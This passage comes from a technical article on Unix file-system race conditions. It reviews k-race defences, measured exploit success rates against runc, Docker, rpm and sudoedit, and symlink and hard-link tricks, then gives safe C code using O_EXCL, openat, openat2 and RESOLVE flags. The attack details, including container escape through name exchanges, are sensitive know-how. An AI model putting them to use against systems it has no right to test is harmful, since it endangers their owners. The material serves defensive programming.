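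Borisov and colleagues also tested a stronger version of the defence, in which the program chose at random between access() and open() in each round. The attacker could no longer prepare the files in a fixed order, but could work out which call was in progress because all three systems let ordinary users see information about other processes. The attacker then still had time to change the final target before the slow lookup reached it. With k = 100, this attack won 19 of 100 trials on Linux, 77 on Solaris and 88 on FreeBSD.

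Dean and Hu's formula was correct, but it relied on the attacker having a substantial chance of losing each race. Tsafrir and colleagues quote a note in which Hu later accepted that the reply had "beautifully and thoroughly demolished" the scheme.

The defence was also slow for large k. On Linux, one access() and open() pair took 3 microseconds, while the k-race took 30 microseconds with k = 7 and 393 with k = 100. Starting a process with only the user's rights and letting it open the file took 135 microseconds, and that method has no race between a permission check and open().

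These trials used old kernels and spinning disks, so the percentages do not predict results on a modern machine with solid-state storage. The trials do disprove Dean and Hu's expectation that faster processors would make the attack harder. Processor speed matters less when the attacker can make the program wait for something else.

### Checking one component at a time

In 2008, Tsafrir and colleagues tried to repair the defence by stopping the attacker from controlling how long each lookup takes. In the original k-race, the program passes the whole path to the kernel in every call, so the attacker can put a maze in the path between calls. In their version, the program splits the path and handles one component at a time.

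For each component, the program first calls lstat(). If the component is a symlink, the program reads its target and resolves that path in the same way. Otherwise, it runs a short k-race on that single name, opens it and, if more of the path remains, moves into the directory. For the path a/b/c, the original method looks up a, b, c and then a, b, c again, while the new one looks up a twice, then b twice, then c twice. Because the two lookups of each name come close together, the directory entry is probably still in memory for the second.

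The program must compare every round with the result of the initial lstat() call. Without that comparison, the attacker could switch to a protected file for the first open() and then put the original file back for all the remaining rounds. The later checks would match one another, but the program would still hold a descriptor for the protected file. The attacker would need to win only two races, no matter how large k was.

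To test the method, Tsafrir and colleagues gave the attacker an unrealistic advantage. The defending program announced each call in shared memory just before making it, so the attacker always knew which call came next. The researchers used five machines with two to eight processors and ran up to six attacking programs at once. The attacker's chance of winning a round was never more than about 6% on a local disk.

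They then calculated B, the average time needed to win k rounds in a row. If one round takes time t and the attacker wins it with probability p, then

B = t / pᵏ

For example, if p = 0.06 and t is 10 milliseconds, an attacker needs 41 days on average to win seven consecutive rounds and about 31 years to win nine. In the worst result on a local disk, the average was a little over a month for k = 7, 2.5 years for k = 8 and 53 years for k = 9. Attempts to slow the program increased both p and t, which partly cancelled the benefit to the attacker.

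On one Linux machine with k = 8, the expected time for an attacker to win the race was billions of years on the local disk, but only about five weeks on a network file system. With k = 9, the network figure was still less than a year. Tsafrir and colleagues concluded that the choice of k did not change dramatically, but a programmer could not rely on the 53-year figure without knowing where the program's files would be. These times are also averages, so some attackers would succeed much sooner.

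The method assumes, as Tsafrir and colleagues stated, that an attacker cannot consistently slow down calls that look up a single component. Cai, Gui and Johnson challenged this assumption in *Exploiting Unix File-System Races via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks* (2009). An algorithmic complexity attack supplies data that makes a normally fast algorithm run slowly. The kernel keeps recently used names in a hash table, which divides them into many short lists to make lookups fast. If an attacker creates many names that fall into the same list, the kernel has to search a long list to find a single name, which slows the lookup of one component without a maze.

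Naeem and Henry note that Cai and colleagues' attack slows the lookup and pauses the program but still has to win the race. However, the k-race protects a program only to the extent that the attacker is likely to lose, and losing becomes less likely if the attacker regains control over the timing.

Tsafrir and colleagues had also outlined a way to remove chance from the method. After opening each directory on the path, the program can read the directory's owner, group and permission bits through the descriptor and use them to check whether the user may continue, without calling access(). *Portably Preventing File Race Attacks with User-Mode Path Resolution*, by Tsafrir, Hertz and colleagues, developed this idea into a deterministic method, meaning one whose security does not depend on the attacker losing a race.

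This doesn't contradict Dean and Hu's theorem, because the program no longer meets the first assumption. It gets the permission information from objects it already has open.

### Win rates in recent software

The k-race experiments tested small programs written for the purpose. Naeem and Henry measured attacks on real software, including runc, a program that starts containers. In CVE-2021-30465, runc checked the directory where it was about to mount a volume, then passed the directory's name to the kernel. If an attacker replaced the directory with a symlink between those steps, runc could expose the host's files inside the container.

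The median race window was at most 27.9 microseconds, and 90% of the measured windows were between 14.4 and 53.4 microseconds. The attack still succeeded in 603 of 2,000 attempts, or 30%, without help from the researchers' test tool. In another 685 attempts, runc rejected the swapped path, and in the remaining 712 the attacker lost the race.

The rates for other programs varied widely:

| Program | Operation the attacker redirected | Wins / attempts |
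|---|---|---|
| runc | Mounting a volume | 603 / 2,000 |
| Docker | Copying files with docker cp | 44 / 200 |
| rpm 4.18.0 | Changing a file's mode during an upgrade | 17 / 100 |
| userdel | Deleting a home directory | 16 / 100 |
| sudoedit | Changing a file's owner | 9 / 200 |
| crun | Mounting a volume | 2 / 2,000 |
| chrony | Changing a socket's mode | 1 / 1,200 |
| rsync | Several operations, including chmod() and unlink() | 0 / 200 |
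| Linux-PAM | Creating a directory at login | 0 / 200 |

Crun is another program for starting containers, and chrony keeps a computer's clock accurate. The chrony attack requires control of the account that its service runs under. When root runs chrony's command-line client, the attacker tries to redirect a permissions change in a directory that this account owns.

The vulnerable versions of rsync and Linux-PAM were exploitable despite their zeros. When Naeem and Henry paused them at the right call with their test tool, Chronos, the attack succeeded in all ten runs for each program. Two hundred failures are also weak evidence that a race is unwinnable. An attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt would still fail 200 times in a row about 13% of the time.

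The win rate for the same flaw can vary widely. The attack on crun succeeded in between 0.10% and 1.6% of attempts on identical virtual machines. For the runc flaw, success rates ranged from 8% to 94% across different batches and set-ups.

The highest success rate against runc came from attacking many containers at once. The researcher who discovered the flaw failed with a small set-up, so he started 19 containers while four programs repeatedly swapped the directory and the link. Six of the 19 escaped. Naeem and Henry repeated this on a virtual machine with 16 processors, and at least one container gained access to the host's files in 94 of 100 launches.

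The 94% is therefore the success rate for a whole launch, and each container's chance was much lower. If the containers' chances were independent, about 14% each would produce that result. The rate per launch is the one that matters for security, because an attacker needs only one container to escape. Adding containers helps less on some machines than on others. On a computer with four processors, the success rate per container fell from 8% with one container to 0.44% with 32, and only 15 of 100 launches with 19 containers succeeded.

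### Exchanging two names in one step

In a simple attack, the attacker deletes a file and then creates a link with the same name. Between the two steps, the name does not exist. If the trusted process looks it up then, it gets an error and may stop.

An attacker can avoid this gap with the RENAME_EXCHANGE option of Linux's renameat2() system call, which swaps two existing names in a single step. The attack on runc uses it to swap a directory with a symlink, so the path always leads to one or the other.

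Dean and Hu's attack program used the older rename() call to replace one file with another in a single step. However, rename() cannot replace a directory with a symlink, which the attacker must do to redirect an ancestor in a path. An exchange can do this, and a second exchange puts the directory back. The name exists throughout, so a program cannot rely on a missing name to detect interference.

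The attacker doesn't need to know exactly when the check happens, because a program can keep exchanging the names throughout the trusted process's run. A simple model gives a rough idea of the odds. Suppose the attacker exchanges the names once every T microseconds and the race window lasts W microseconds, with W no longer than T. Only every second exchange puts the link in place of the directory, so the chance that one of these falls within the window is

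W / 2T

For a window of 28 microseconds and an exchange every 100 microseconds, the attacker's chance is 14%. Real results also depend on how the kernel schedules the two programs and how long each exchange takes. In this model, halving the window only halves the attacker's chance, and the attacker can compensate by trying twice as often.

### Using a win rate to judge the risk

For an attacker who can try repeatedly, the number of attempts matters as much as the success rate. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the probability of at least one success in n independent attempts is

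1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At crun's rate of 0.1%, about 700 attempts give an even chance of success, and 3,000 give a 95% chance. If the less trusted party can start the program whenever they like, as with a setuid program, 3,000 attempts may not take long. If the program runs once a night, 700 attempts take almost two years.

A reviewer estimating the risk should find out who can start the trusted process, how often it runs, whether several copies can run at once, and whether a failed attempt raises an alarm or only produces an error that nobody reads. The race window may also be long. In sudoedit, it stayed open until the user's chosen editor exited.

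These answers can help decide how urgently a flaw needs fixing, but a low estimate is no reason to leave it in place. The estimate describes one attack on one machine, and someone may later find a way to slow the program down or run more copies of it. A short window or a second check by name may make a particular attack less likely to succeed, but neither fixes the flaw, because the program can still check one object and use another.

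The repair to runc removed that possibility by keeping the checked directory open and mounting the volume through its descriptor. Naeem and Henry attacked the repaired version with 19 containers and four swapping programs, and none of 50 launches succeeded. From that result alone, the true success rate could still be as high as about 7%. They also paused the repaired version just before the mount and replaced the directory with a link. In all 50 of those runs, runc mounted the volume on the original directory.

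## Creating, opening and changing a single file safely

The repaired runc was safe because it kept a handle to the directory it had checked. A program can do the same with a single file. In the simplest case, only root can change the path to the directory, but the less trusted party can create, rename and delete entries inside it, so only the last name in the path is in doubt. The methods below don't protect against swapped ancestor directories.

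### Creating a new file

Checking that a name is free and then creating the file is unsafe. Suppose a root program calls lstat() on /tmp/report, finds nothing there, and calls open() with O_CREAT, the flag that creates a missing file. O_CREAT also accepts an existing file, so if another user puts a symlink there after the check, the kernel follows it. Programs often add O_TRUNC, which would empty the link's target.

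A symlink's target doesn't have to exist. *RaceGuard* (Cowan, Beattie and colleagues) describes a "dangling symlink" that points to an unused name such as /etc/nologin. The program follows the link and creates a file there, which on many systems stops ordinary users from logging in.

The safe way to create a file is a single open() call with both O_CREAT and O_EXCL. The kernel either creates the file or returns the error EEXIST because the name is taken. According to *open(3p)* in the POSIX Programmer's Manual, which describes the standard for Unix-like systems, the check and the creation are atomic, so a competing call cannot run between them. The call also fails if the name belongs to a symlink, wherever it leads, or to a hard link, a FIFO or an ordinary file, which prevents attacks that rely on a planted link.

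A program that gets EEXIST should choose another name or stop. It can also delete the entry and try again, because unlink() removes a link and not its target, but it must use O_EXCL again. O_EXCL has no defined meaning without O_CREAT, except for block devices on Linux. According to the Linux manual, it works on the network file system NFS only with protocol version 3 or later and kernel version 2.6 or later.

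The program should set the file's permissions in the call that creates it. If it creates the file with mode 0666 and tightens the mode afterwards, someone may open the file in the meantime and keep a working descriptor. The mode doesn't restrict the descriptor that the creating call returns, so a program can create a read-only file and still write to it through that descriptor.

### Temporary files

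An unpredictable name helps protect a program's scratch file from planted links, but it isn't enough on its own. The old library function mktemp() returns an unused name and leaves the program to create the file later. Someone who guesses or discovers the name in the meantime can put a link there.

Cowan and colleagues tested this with a modified mktemp() that printed the filename and paused for 30 seconds. They attacked four programs, including the version-control system RCS, and made each one overwrite the wrong file. The printed name and the pause made the attack much easier, so the test shows what a successful attack can do but doesn't measure how often attacks would normally succeed.

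The replacement, mkstemp(), chooses a random name, creates the file with O_EXCL and returns a descriptor. According to Arch Linux's *mkstemp(3)*, it gives the file mode 0600, so only the owner can read or write it. Very old versions of the GNU C library used 0666. The random name is still useful because an attacker who knows a fixed name can create a file there first and make every O_EXCL call fail.

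The program should keep using the descriptor. If it closes the file and reopens it by name, it again depends on which file the directory lists under that name. In /tmp, the sticky bit stops other users from replacing a file that root owns. In a shared directory without the sticky bit, they can replace it even if its name is random.

When a program needs several temporary files, or has to pass file names to another program, mkdtemp() is more convenient. It creates a randomly named directory that only its owner can enter. The underlying mkdir() call fails if the name already exists, as open() does with O_CREAT and O_EXCL. Other users can't create files or links inside the directory, so the program can use ordinary names there, as long as nobody else can rename the directory itself.

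Linux can also create a file with no name. When a program passes open() a directory and the O_TMPFILE flag, the kernel creates an inode on that directory's file system without adding a directory entry. An attacker has no name to guess or replace, and the file disappears when the last descriptor closes.

To keep the file, the program can write the contents, set the owner and mode, and then add a name with linkat(), so other users never see a half-written file. linkat() fails if the name already exists, so it can't overwrite anything, but it also can't replace an old version. When used with O_TMPFILE, O_EXCL loses its usual meaning and instead prevents the program from ever giving the file a name. O_TMPFILE requires Linux 3.11 or later and a file system that supports it, such as ext4, XFS, Btrfs or tmpfs.

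### Opening an existing file

Binmail calls lstat() and then open(), which is unsafe because it looks up the name twice. The Software Engineering Institute's C coding rule *Avoid race conditions while checking for the existence of a symbolic link* replaces the two calls with one open() using O_NOFOLLOW. This call fails if the final component of the path is a symlink, so there is no gap between the check and the open.

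The rule gives an older method for systems without O_NOFOLLOW. The program calls lstat() on the name, opens it, calls fstat() on the descriptor, and compares the device and inode numbers. If they differ, someone swapped the file and the program stops. This detects the swap only after the program has opened the wrong file, and opening it may already have done damage. For example, calling open() with O_TRUNC empties the file.

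Any program that checks a file after opening it has the same problem. It should open the file without O_TRUNC, check it, and then empty it with ftruncate(), which works on the descriptor.

O_NOFOLLOW excludes only symlinks. The program should next call fstat() on the descriptor and check three things:

- **Type.** The object should be a regular file, unless the program expects something else.
- **Owner.** If the program expects one of Ann's files, a file owned by root is the wrong one. If it expects a file of its own, one that Ann owns may contain false data or give her access to whatever the program writes.
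- **Link count.** A count above one means that the file has another name somewhere.

### What the link count can show

O_NOFOLLOW does not reject hard links because every file name is a hard link, including the original (Orlitzky, 2020). fstat() returns the same owner, mode and link count whichever name the program opens.

A link count of two means the file has another name, but doesn't show where that name is or who made it. SEI suggests refusing every file with more than one link. This also rejects files with legitimate hard links, such as those some backup programs make, and lets someone block the program's access to a file by adding another link to it.

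A count of one is not proof of safety either, because an attacker can lower it after the program opens the file. Suppose Ann owns the directory and the kernel lets her make hard links to files she doesn't own:

| Step | Trusted process (runs as root) | Less trusted party (Ann) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | | Creates a hard link to a protected file in her directory. |
| 2 | Opens Ann's name for the file with O_NOFOLLOW. It is a regular file, so the call succeeds. | |
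| 3 | | Deletes her link. The original name remains. |
| 4 | Calls fstat() on the descriptor. The link count is now one. | |
| 5 | Calls fchmod() on the descriptor and changes the protected file's permissions. | |

The descriptor refers to the same inode throughout, but the inode's link count changes. Orlitzky's test program performed both the attacker's steps and the checking program's steps in sequence, so it shows that the check can fail but doesn't measure how often an attacker would win the race. He found link-count checks in systemd-tmpfiles and OpenRC's checkpath, which both run as root to prepare files for services. Systemd also relies on a kernel setting, protected_hardlinks, that restricts who may create hard links.

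Orlitzky concludes that no test can identify a dangerous hard link, and that root should switch to the user's identity before working in that user's directory. The owner check does help in one common case, when the program expects Ann's file but the descriptor refers to a file owned by root, because Ann cannot hide the mismatch by deleting one of the file's names. It doesn't help when the program expects a root-owned file, for example because its job is to give that file to Ann.

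Using separate file systems also limits the damage, because a hard link cannot point to a file on another file system. In SEI's example, /home is on a different file system from /etc/passwd, so users cannot create hard links to the password file in their home directories. They can still create hard links to other files under /home.

### FIFOs and devices

Opening a file can have effects before the program can call fstat(). A planted FIFO can make the program wait, and opening a tape device may rewind the tape.

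With O_NONBLOCK, opening a FIFO for reading succeeds immediately instead of waiting for a writer, and opening it for writing fails if no process has it open for reading. The program can then check the file type and clear the flag for a regular file. O_NOCTTY stops a planted terminal from becoming the process's controlling terminal. Neither flag prevents a device from reacting when the program opens it.

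To avoid that on Linux, the program can find the file before opening it:

1. It calls open() with O_PATH and O_NOFOLLOW. This returns a descriptor that identifies the object without opening it.
2. It calls fstat() on the descriptor and stops unless the object is a regular file. This check also catches symlinks, because with these two flags the call returns a descriptor for the link itself instead of an error.
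3. It opens /proc/self/fd/N, where N is the descriptor's number. The kernel goes directly to the object behind the descriptor, so changes to the original name make no difference. This call must not use O_NOFOLLOW, because the entry in /proc is a link.

The third step requires the /proc file system. LKML's *[GIT PULL 08/16 for v7.2] vfs openat2* (2026), a Linux kernel mailing list request to merge changes into version 7.2, includes two simpler options. O_EMPTYPATH reopens an O_PATH descriptor without /proc, and OPENAT2_REGULAR makes openat2() open only regular files. According to Chowdhury's *[PATCH v6 1/4] openat2*, combining OPENAT2_REGULAR with O_CREAT either creates a regular file or opens an existing one. Programs that use these flags will still need another method on older kernels.

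### Changing a file's owner or mode

Opening a file safely doesn't help if the program later changes it by name. The program should use fchown(), fchmod() and ftruncate() on the descriptor instead of chown(), chmod() and truncate() on the path. These calls fail on a descriptor opened with O_PATH, so the program needs one from an ordinary open().

The text editor nano had a symlink race in its emergency save from version 2.2.0 until a fix in 2024. If nano was killed during editing, it saved the text in an emergency file, then changed the file's mode and owner by name. An attacker could replace the file with a symlink before those calls. *File nano-CVE-2024-5742.patch of Package nano.18406* (Schulenberg, 2024) makes both changes through the file descriptor instead. Red Hat rates the flaw as low severity in *CVE-2024-5742* because the attacker must be able to kill another user's nano session.

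A descriptor also gives any process that holds it access to the file. By default, it stays open when a process starts another program, so a root process could pass an open protected file to an editor running as Ann. O_CLOEXEC makes the kernel close the descriptor when the new program starts.

### Replacing a file

A program can change a file by writing a new one and renaming it over the old name, instead of overwriting the existing file. Before the rename, it sets the new file's owner and mode through the file descriptor. According to Arch Linux's *rename(2)*, the replacement is atomic, so another process that looks up the name never finds it missing.

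If the name being replaced is a symlink, rename() replaces the link and leaves its target alone. If it is a hard link to a protected file, rename() replaces only that name, and the file keeps its contents and other names. The program doesn't need to test for either kind of link, because it never opens or changes the old file.

Replacing a file this way also breaks legitimate links. If a user keeps a configuration file elsewhere and links to it, an ordinary file replaces the link and the real configuration file stays unchanged. The new file also doesn't inherit the old one's owner, mode or other attributes.

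The temporary name is also vulnerable, because rename() looks it up again. In a shared directory without the sticky bit, Ann could replace the temporary file just before the rename, and the program would install her file under the final name. The program can prevent this by writing the new file in a directory that only it can change. That directory must be on the same mounted file system as the destination, or rename() fails with the error EXDEV.

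### Acting for another user

To avoid the race between access() and open(), a setuid program might open Ann's file as root and then use fstat() to see whether its permission bits allow her to read it.

Tsafrir and colleagues show why a program can't rely on fstat() to check whether a user may read a file. Suppose only the owner can enter the directory x, but the permissions on the file x/y allow everyone to read it. Another user, Ann, cannot reach y, yet fstat() on the file's descriptor would suggest that she can read it. This is because fstat() describes only the file, while her access also depends on every directory along the path.

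The program can avoid the problem by taking Ann's identity before it calls open(). It switches to her groups, sets its effective user ID to hers, opens the file and switches back. The kernel checks her permissions on every directory and on the file in the same call that returns the descriptor, so any links she uses can lead only to files she could have opened herself. SEI says dropping to the user's privileges is often the simplest solution.

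The main objection is that the calls for changing identity are unreliable across systems. Chen, Wagner and Dean compared them on Linux, Solaris and FreeBSD in *Setuid Demystified* and described them as "poorly designed, insufficiently documented, and widely misunderstood". Dean and Hu warn that the same call can behave differently on different systems and may fail silently. A program that is supposed to be acting as Ann could then open /etc/shadow as root.

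In Linux kernels 2.2.0 to 2.2.15, according to SEI, a program that tried to give up root with setuid(getuid()) could keep its privileges. A program should therefore check that the change worked. After a permanent change, it can try to become root again and exit if the attempt succeeds. OpenBSD describes a similar approach in its remote-login software OpenSSH, which prefers setresuid() because its meaning is unambiguous. Where that call is missing, OpenSSH tries to restore the old identity and exits if the attempt succeeds.

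Another method uses a child process, so that the main program never has to switch back and forth:

1. The trusted process starts a child and sets up a Unix-domain socket, a channel between processes on the same machine.
2. The child permanently gives up its extra privileges, checks that they are gone and opens the file as Ann.
3. It sends the open descriptor through the socket and exits.
4. The trusted process checks the file's type with fstat() and uses the descriptor.

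Dean and Hu preferred this to switching identities, though they considered the overhead of starting a child process relatively high. Tsafrir and colleagues object that the child still depends on the same unreliable calls, and that passing a descriptor also has serious portability problems. These objections matter most for software that must run on many kinds of Unix. A program written for current Linux can use either method if it checks that the change of identity worked.

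### Rewriting a vulnerable function

Suppose a root service saves reports for Ann in /srv/outbox. She can create and delete entries there, but only root can change the path to the directory. The service uses this C function:

```c
int save_report(const char *path, const char *text,
                size_t len, uid_t user)
{
    struct stat st;
    if (lstat(path, &st) == 0 && S_ISLNK(st.st_mode))
        return -1;
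    int fd = open(path, O_WRONLY | O_CREAT | O_TRUNC, 0644);
    if (fd < 0)
        return -1;
    write(fd, text, len);
    close(fd);
    return chown(path, user, -1);
}
```

It looks up the path three times, in lstat(), open() and chown(), and Ann can change the entry before each one. The rewrite takes four steps:

1. **Change the owner through the descriptor.** Replacing chown() with fchown() removes the last lookup. This is not enough by itself, because open() may have reached the wrong file, and fchown() would then give that file to Ann.
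2. **Create a new file every time.** O_CREAT with O_EXCL replaces both the lstat() check and O_TRUNC. The descriptor now always refers to a new file, but the function fails if an earlier report exists.
3. **Write the report elsewhere and rename it.** The service creates the file in a staging directory that only root can enter, on the same mounted file system, and then moves it over the old report.
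4. **Check every result.** The original ignored errors from write(), so a full disk could have left Ann with an incomplete report.

In the new version, the service has already opened both directories and passes their descriptors to the function. The calls openat(), renameat() and unlinkat() look up names relative to these descriptors. The helper write_all() repeats write() until it has written all the text.

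```c
int save_report(int staging, int outbox, const char *name,
                const char *text, size_t len, uid_t user)
{
    int fd = openat(staging, "report.new",
                    O_WRONLY | O_CREAT | O_EXCL | O_CLOEXEC, 0600);
    if (fd < 0)
        return -1;

    if (write_all(fd, text, len) != 0 ||
        fchmod(fd, 0644) != 0 ||
        fchown(fd, user, -1) != 0 ||
        fsync(fd) != 0 ||
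        renameat(staging, "report.new", outbox, name) != 0) {
        unlinkat(staging, "report.new", 0);
        close(fd);
        return -1;
    }
    return close(fd);
}
```

A fixed temporary name is safe here because only root can enter the staging directory. If a crash leaves report.new behind, later calls fail until the service removes it. The name argument must be a single component such as report.txt, since a slash would let the path pass through directories that Ann controls.

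The table compares the two versions when Ann has put something at the report's name, assuming the kernel's link protections are off.

| What Ann puts there | Original function | Rewritten function |
|---|---|---|
| A symlink, before lstat() | Refuses to write | Replaces the link |
| A symlink, between lstat() and open() | Overwrites the target and makes Ann its owner | Replaces the link |
| A hard link to a protected file | Overwrites the file and makes Ann its owner | Removes that name and leaves the file alone |
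| A FIFO | Waits until someone opens it for reading | Replaces the FIFO |
| A directory | Returns an error | Returns an error |

Once the rename succeeds, Ann owns the report and can edit or replace it. If the service needs a reliable record of what it wrote, it has to keep its own copy where she cannot change it.

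## Walking a path through directories that others control

The rewritten save_report() is safe only because the file name it receives is a single component. Suppose the service now has to create site/logs/today.txt below /srv/projects. Only root can rename /srv/projects, but Ann owns "site" and "logs", so she can replace "logs" with a symlink to /etc.

If the service opens the full path with O_NOFOLLOW, the kernel tests only whether "today.txt" is a symlink. It follows the link at "logs" and creates /etc/today.txt. Adding O_EXCL doesn't help, because /etc has no file with that name.

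### Why checking the whole path first fails

Many programs call realpath(), which follows every symlink in a path and returns the resulting absolute path. They check that the result begins with /srv/projects/ and then open it. *Traversal-resistant file APIs* (Neil, 2025) gives the same sequence in Go and shows that it is still a race. realpath() returns only text, so open() looks up every component again, and Ann can put her link at "logs" after the check.

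The comparison can also go wrong without a race. The path /srv/projects-old/key begins with "/srv/projects", so a program that checks for that prefix without a final slash will accept it.

Checking the text of a path can be enough if the attacker supplies only the name and cannot change the file system. Neil gives two common cases where that condition fails. An archive can contain a symlink followed by a file whose path goes through it, and a container runtime may give untrusted code access to part of the host's file system.

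The Go library filepath-securejoin began in 2017 as a way for container software to combine a root directory and an untrusted path into one safe string. Naeem and Henry point out that a function that returns a string cannot stop an attacker from changing a component of the path before the caller uses it. According to the library's release notes, its developer Aleksa Sarai found the problem "far more complicated" with racing attackers, and went on to develop the openat2() system call and a library called libpathrs.

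### Opening one component at a time

The portable solution is to open each directory on the path separately and look up the next name relative to its descriptor:

1. Open the root of the permitted tree, here /srv/projects, through a path that only root can change. Keep the descriptor.
2. Split the remaining path at the slashes. Refuse empty components, "." and "..".
3. Open each ancestor with openat(), using the descriptor of the directory before it and the flags O_DIRECTORY and O_NOFOLLOW. If the call fails, stop.
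4. Create, open, rename or delete the final component relative to the last descriptor, with openat(), renameat() or unlinkat().

This C function carries out steps 2 and 3. It returns a descriptor for the directory that should contain the final component:

```c
int open_parent(int root, char *path, const char **last)
{
    int dir = openat(root, ".", O_RDONLY | O_DIRECTORY | O_CLOEXEC);
    char *name = path, *slash;

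    while (dir >= 0 && (slash = strchr(name, '/')) != NULL) {
        *slash = '\0';
        int next = -1;
        if (allowed(name))
            next = openat(dir, name, O_RDONLY | O_DIRECTORY |
                                     O_NOFOLLOW | O_CLOEXEC);
        close(dir);
        dir = next;
        name = slash + 1;
    }
    if (dir >= 0 && !allowed(name)) {
        close(dir);
        return -1;
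    }
    *last = name;
    return dir;
}
```

The helper allowed() returns false for an empty string, "." and "..". An absolute path starts with a slash, so its first component is empty and the function rejects it.

openat() alone is not enough. According to a proposal for Go's file functions, it accepts absolute paths, paths that leave the starting directory and symlinks that lead outside it. The protection comes from passing it one checked path component at a time.

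A trailing slash can undo that protection. If "f" is a symlink to a directory, openat() with O_NOFOLLOW rejects "f" but follows "f/", because the slash makes the kernel resolve the link to a directory. Go's developers overlooked this in os.Root, the standard library's type for confined file access. Their fix strips trailing slashes when an operation begins, records that they were there, and never puts them back on a component. The function above rejects any path that ends in a slash.

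### An exchange during the walk

Suppose Ann has prepared a symlink to /etc at site/spare and exchanges it with "logs" while the service is working:

| Step | Trusted process (runs as root) | Less trusted party (Ann) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opens "site" relative to its descriptor for /srv/projects. | |
| 2 | Opens "logs" relative to its descriptor for "site". It is a directory, so the call succeeds. | |
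| 3 | | Exchanges "logs" and "spare". The path site/logs now leads to /etc. |
| 4 | Creates "today.txt" relative to its descriptor for the original "logs" directory. | |

The new file goes into Ann's directory, which is now called "spare", and /etc doesn't change. If Ann makes the exchange before step 2, the service finds a symlink at "logs" and stops with an error. She can make the operation fail as often as she likes but can't redirect it through the link.

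The walk doesn't guarantee that the directory stays in place. After step 2, Ann could move the original "logs" to her home directory if both are on the same file system, and the service would create the file there. If the file must stay below /srv/projects, the service needs to put it in a directory that Ann cannot move.

### Parent references and permitted links

Moving a directory becomes more dangerous when the path contains "..". Suppose the service accepts site/logs/../../shared.txt, which normally leads to /srv/projects/shared.txt. After the service enters "logs", Ann moves that directory to /home/ann/logs. The two ".."s now lead to /home, and the service opens /home/shared.txt. Neil describes a similar race in which the attacker moves a directory up one level during the walk.

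Refusing ".." is the simplest defence. A program that must support ".." can keep a descriptor for each directory it enters and return to the previous one when it meets "..". Moving a directory doesn't change the route back, because the program never uses the kernel to look up the current parent. If ".." would lead above the root descriptor, the program stops.

To support symlinks, the program can read the link with readlinkat() when openat() refuses a component, put the components of the link's target in front of the rest of the path, and continue from the directory that contains the link. If the target is absolute, the program must either refuse it or start again from the root descriptor. Ann may replace the link before the program reads it, but this is harmless because the program applies the same checks to every component of whatever target it gets.

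The program also needs a limit on how many links it follows, since two links can point to each other. Linux allows at most 40 in one path.

### Letting the kernel confine the walk

Since version 5.6, Linux can do the whole walk in one openat2() call. The caller supplies a starting directory, a path and a structure containing the usual open() flags and a set of rules for resolving the path. Linux man-pages' *openat2(2)* describes the following rules:

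| Flag | What the kernel does | Error on refusal | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|---|
| RESOLVE_BENEATH | Refuses absolute paths, absolute symlinks, and any ".." or relative link that leaves the starting directory | EXDEV | Uploads, archives and project files |
| RESOLVE_IN_ROOT | Treats the starting directory as "/", so absolute links and surplus ".." components stay inside it | EXDEV if it detects an escape | Container images and other complete system trees |
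| RESOLVE_NO_SYMLINKS | Refuses a symlink anywhere in the path | ELOOP | Trees that should contain no links |
| RESOLVE_NO_MAGICLINKS | Refuses the special links in /proc | ELOOP | Almost any untrusted path |
| RESOLVE_NO_XDEV | Refuses to cross a mount point, including a bind mount | EXDEV | Deleting or scanning one file system |

RESOLVE_BENEATH and RESOLVE_IN_ROOT handle absolute symlinks differently. Suppose a container image contains a symlink from /usr/bin/editor to /etc/alternatives/editor. RESOLVE_BENEATH rejects the symlink because its target is absolute. With RESOLVE_IN_ROOT, the kernel looks for /etc/alternatives/editor inside the image, as a program running in the container would. A call can use only one of the two flags.

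RESOLVE_IN_ROOT is like a chroot() that lasts for a single call, but it is stricter. Sarai (2020), in *[PATCH man-pages v2 0/2] document openat2(2)*, explains that the kernel detects attempts to escape during ".." lookups, which it does not do for chroot().

Magic links are entries such as /proc/self/fd/3 that look like symlinks but take the kernel directly to an object. In a container, a magic link may lead to an object on the host. RESOLVE_BENEATH and RESOLVE_IN_ROOT currently block magic links too, but the Linux man-pages warn that this may change, so callers should also set RESOLVE_NO_MAGICLINKS.

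RESOLVE_NO_SYMLINKS doesn't by itself keep a path inside the starting directory. An absolute path or ../../etc/passwd may contain no symlinks, so a program that must refuse both symlinks and paths that leave the directory has to combine it with RESOLVE_BENEATH. It should refuse symlinks only where they have no legitimate use, because many people organize their files with them.

Hard links pass all five tests. If Ann has made site/logs/today.txt a hard link to a protected file, the kernel finds an ordinary directory entry beneath the starting directory and opens the protected file. The program still has to check the file's owner, or put a new file under that name instead of writing to the existing one.

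The RESOLVE flags don't check the file's type either, so OPENAT2_REGULAR is still useful alongside them. According to the Linux kernel's *kernel/linux.git/fs/open.c, branch v7.2.2* (2026), openat2() fails with the new error EFTYPE if the flag is set and the file isn't a regular file. open() and openat() can't use the flag because its bit lies outside their 32-bit flags argument.

The openat2() call opens files and directories but has no versions for deleting, renaming or changing ownership. For those operations, the program opens the parent directory with openat2() and then uses the final name relative to that descriptor:

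```c
struct open_how how = {
    .flags = O_PATH | O_DIRECTORY | O_CLOEXEC,
    .resolve = RESOLVE_BENEATH | RESOLVE_NO_MAGICLINKS,
};
int parent = openat2(root, "site/logs", &how, sizeof(how));
if (parent >= 0)
    unlinkat(parent, "today.txt", 0);
```

The initializer sets any unnamed fields to zero, which matters because later kernels may add fields. The GNU C Library has provided an openat2() function since version 2.43. With older versions, programs have to call openat2 through syscall().

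### When to retry

With RESOLVE_BENEATH or RESOLVE_IN_ROOT, openat2() can return EAGAIN when the path, or a symlink on it, contains "..". The error means that something moved during the lookup and the kernel could not verify that ".." stayed inside the tree. An unrelated rename elsewhere on the machine can also cause it, so the error doesn't prove an attack.

The program can repeat the same call, but it needs a deadline so that an attacker cannot keep it busy forever. As a rough guide, libpathrs' *CHANGELOG.md* reports that no operation exceeded a one-millisecond deadline in more than 50,000 trials with over 200,000 operations, even under the worst attack the developers tried. A busier machine may need longer.

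EXDEV and ELOOP mean the path broke a rule, so the program should report the error instead of retrying with fewer flags. On a kernel older than 5.6, openat2() returns ENOSYS. The safe fallback is the component walk, since plain openat() would silently remove the protection.

Another flag, RESOLVE_CACHED, causes EAGAIN when the kernel cannot finish the lookup from its cache. The flag makes some programs faster and has no security purpose. After this error, a program should retry without RESOLVE_CACHED but keep its other flags.

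### FreeBSD and macOS

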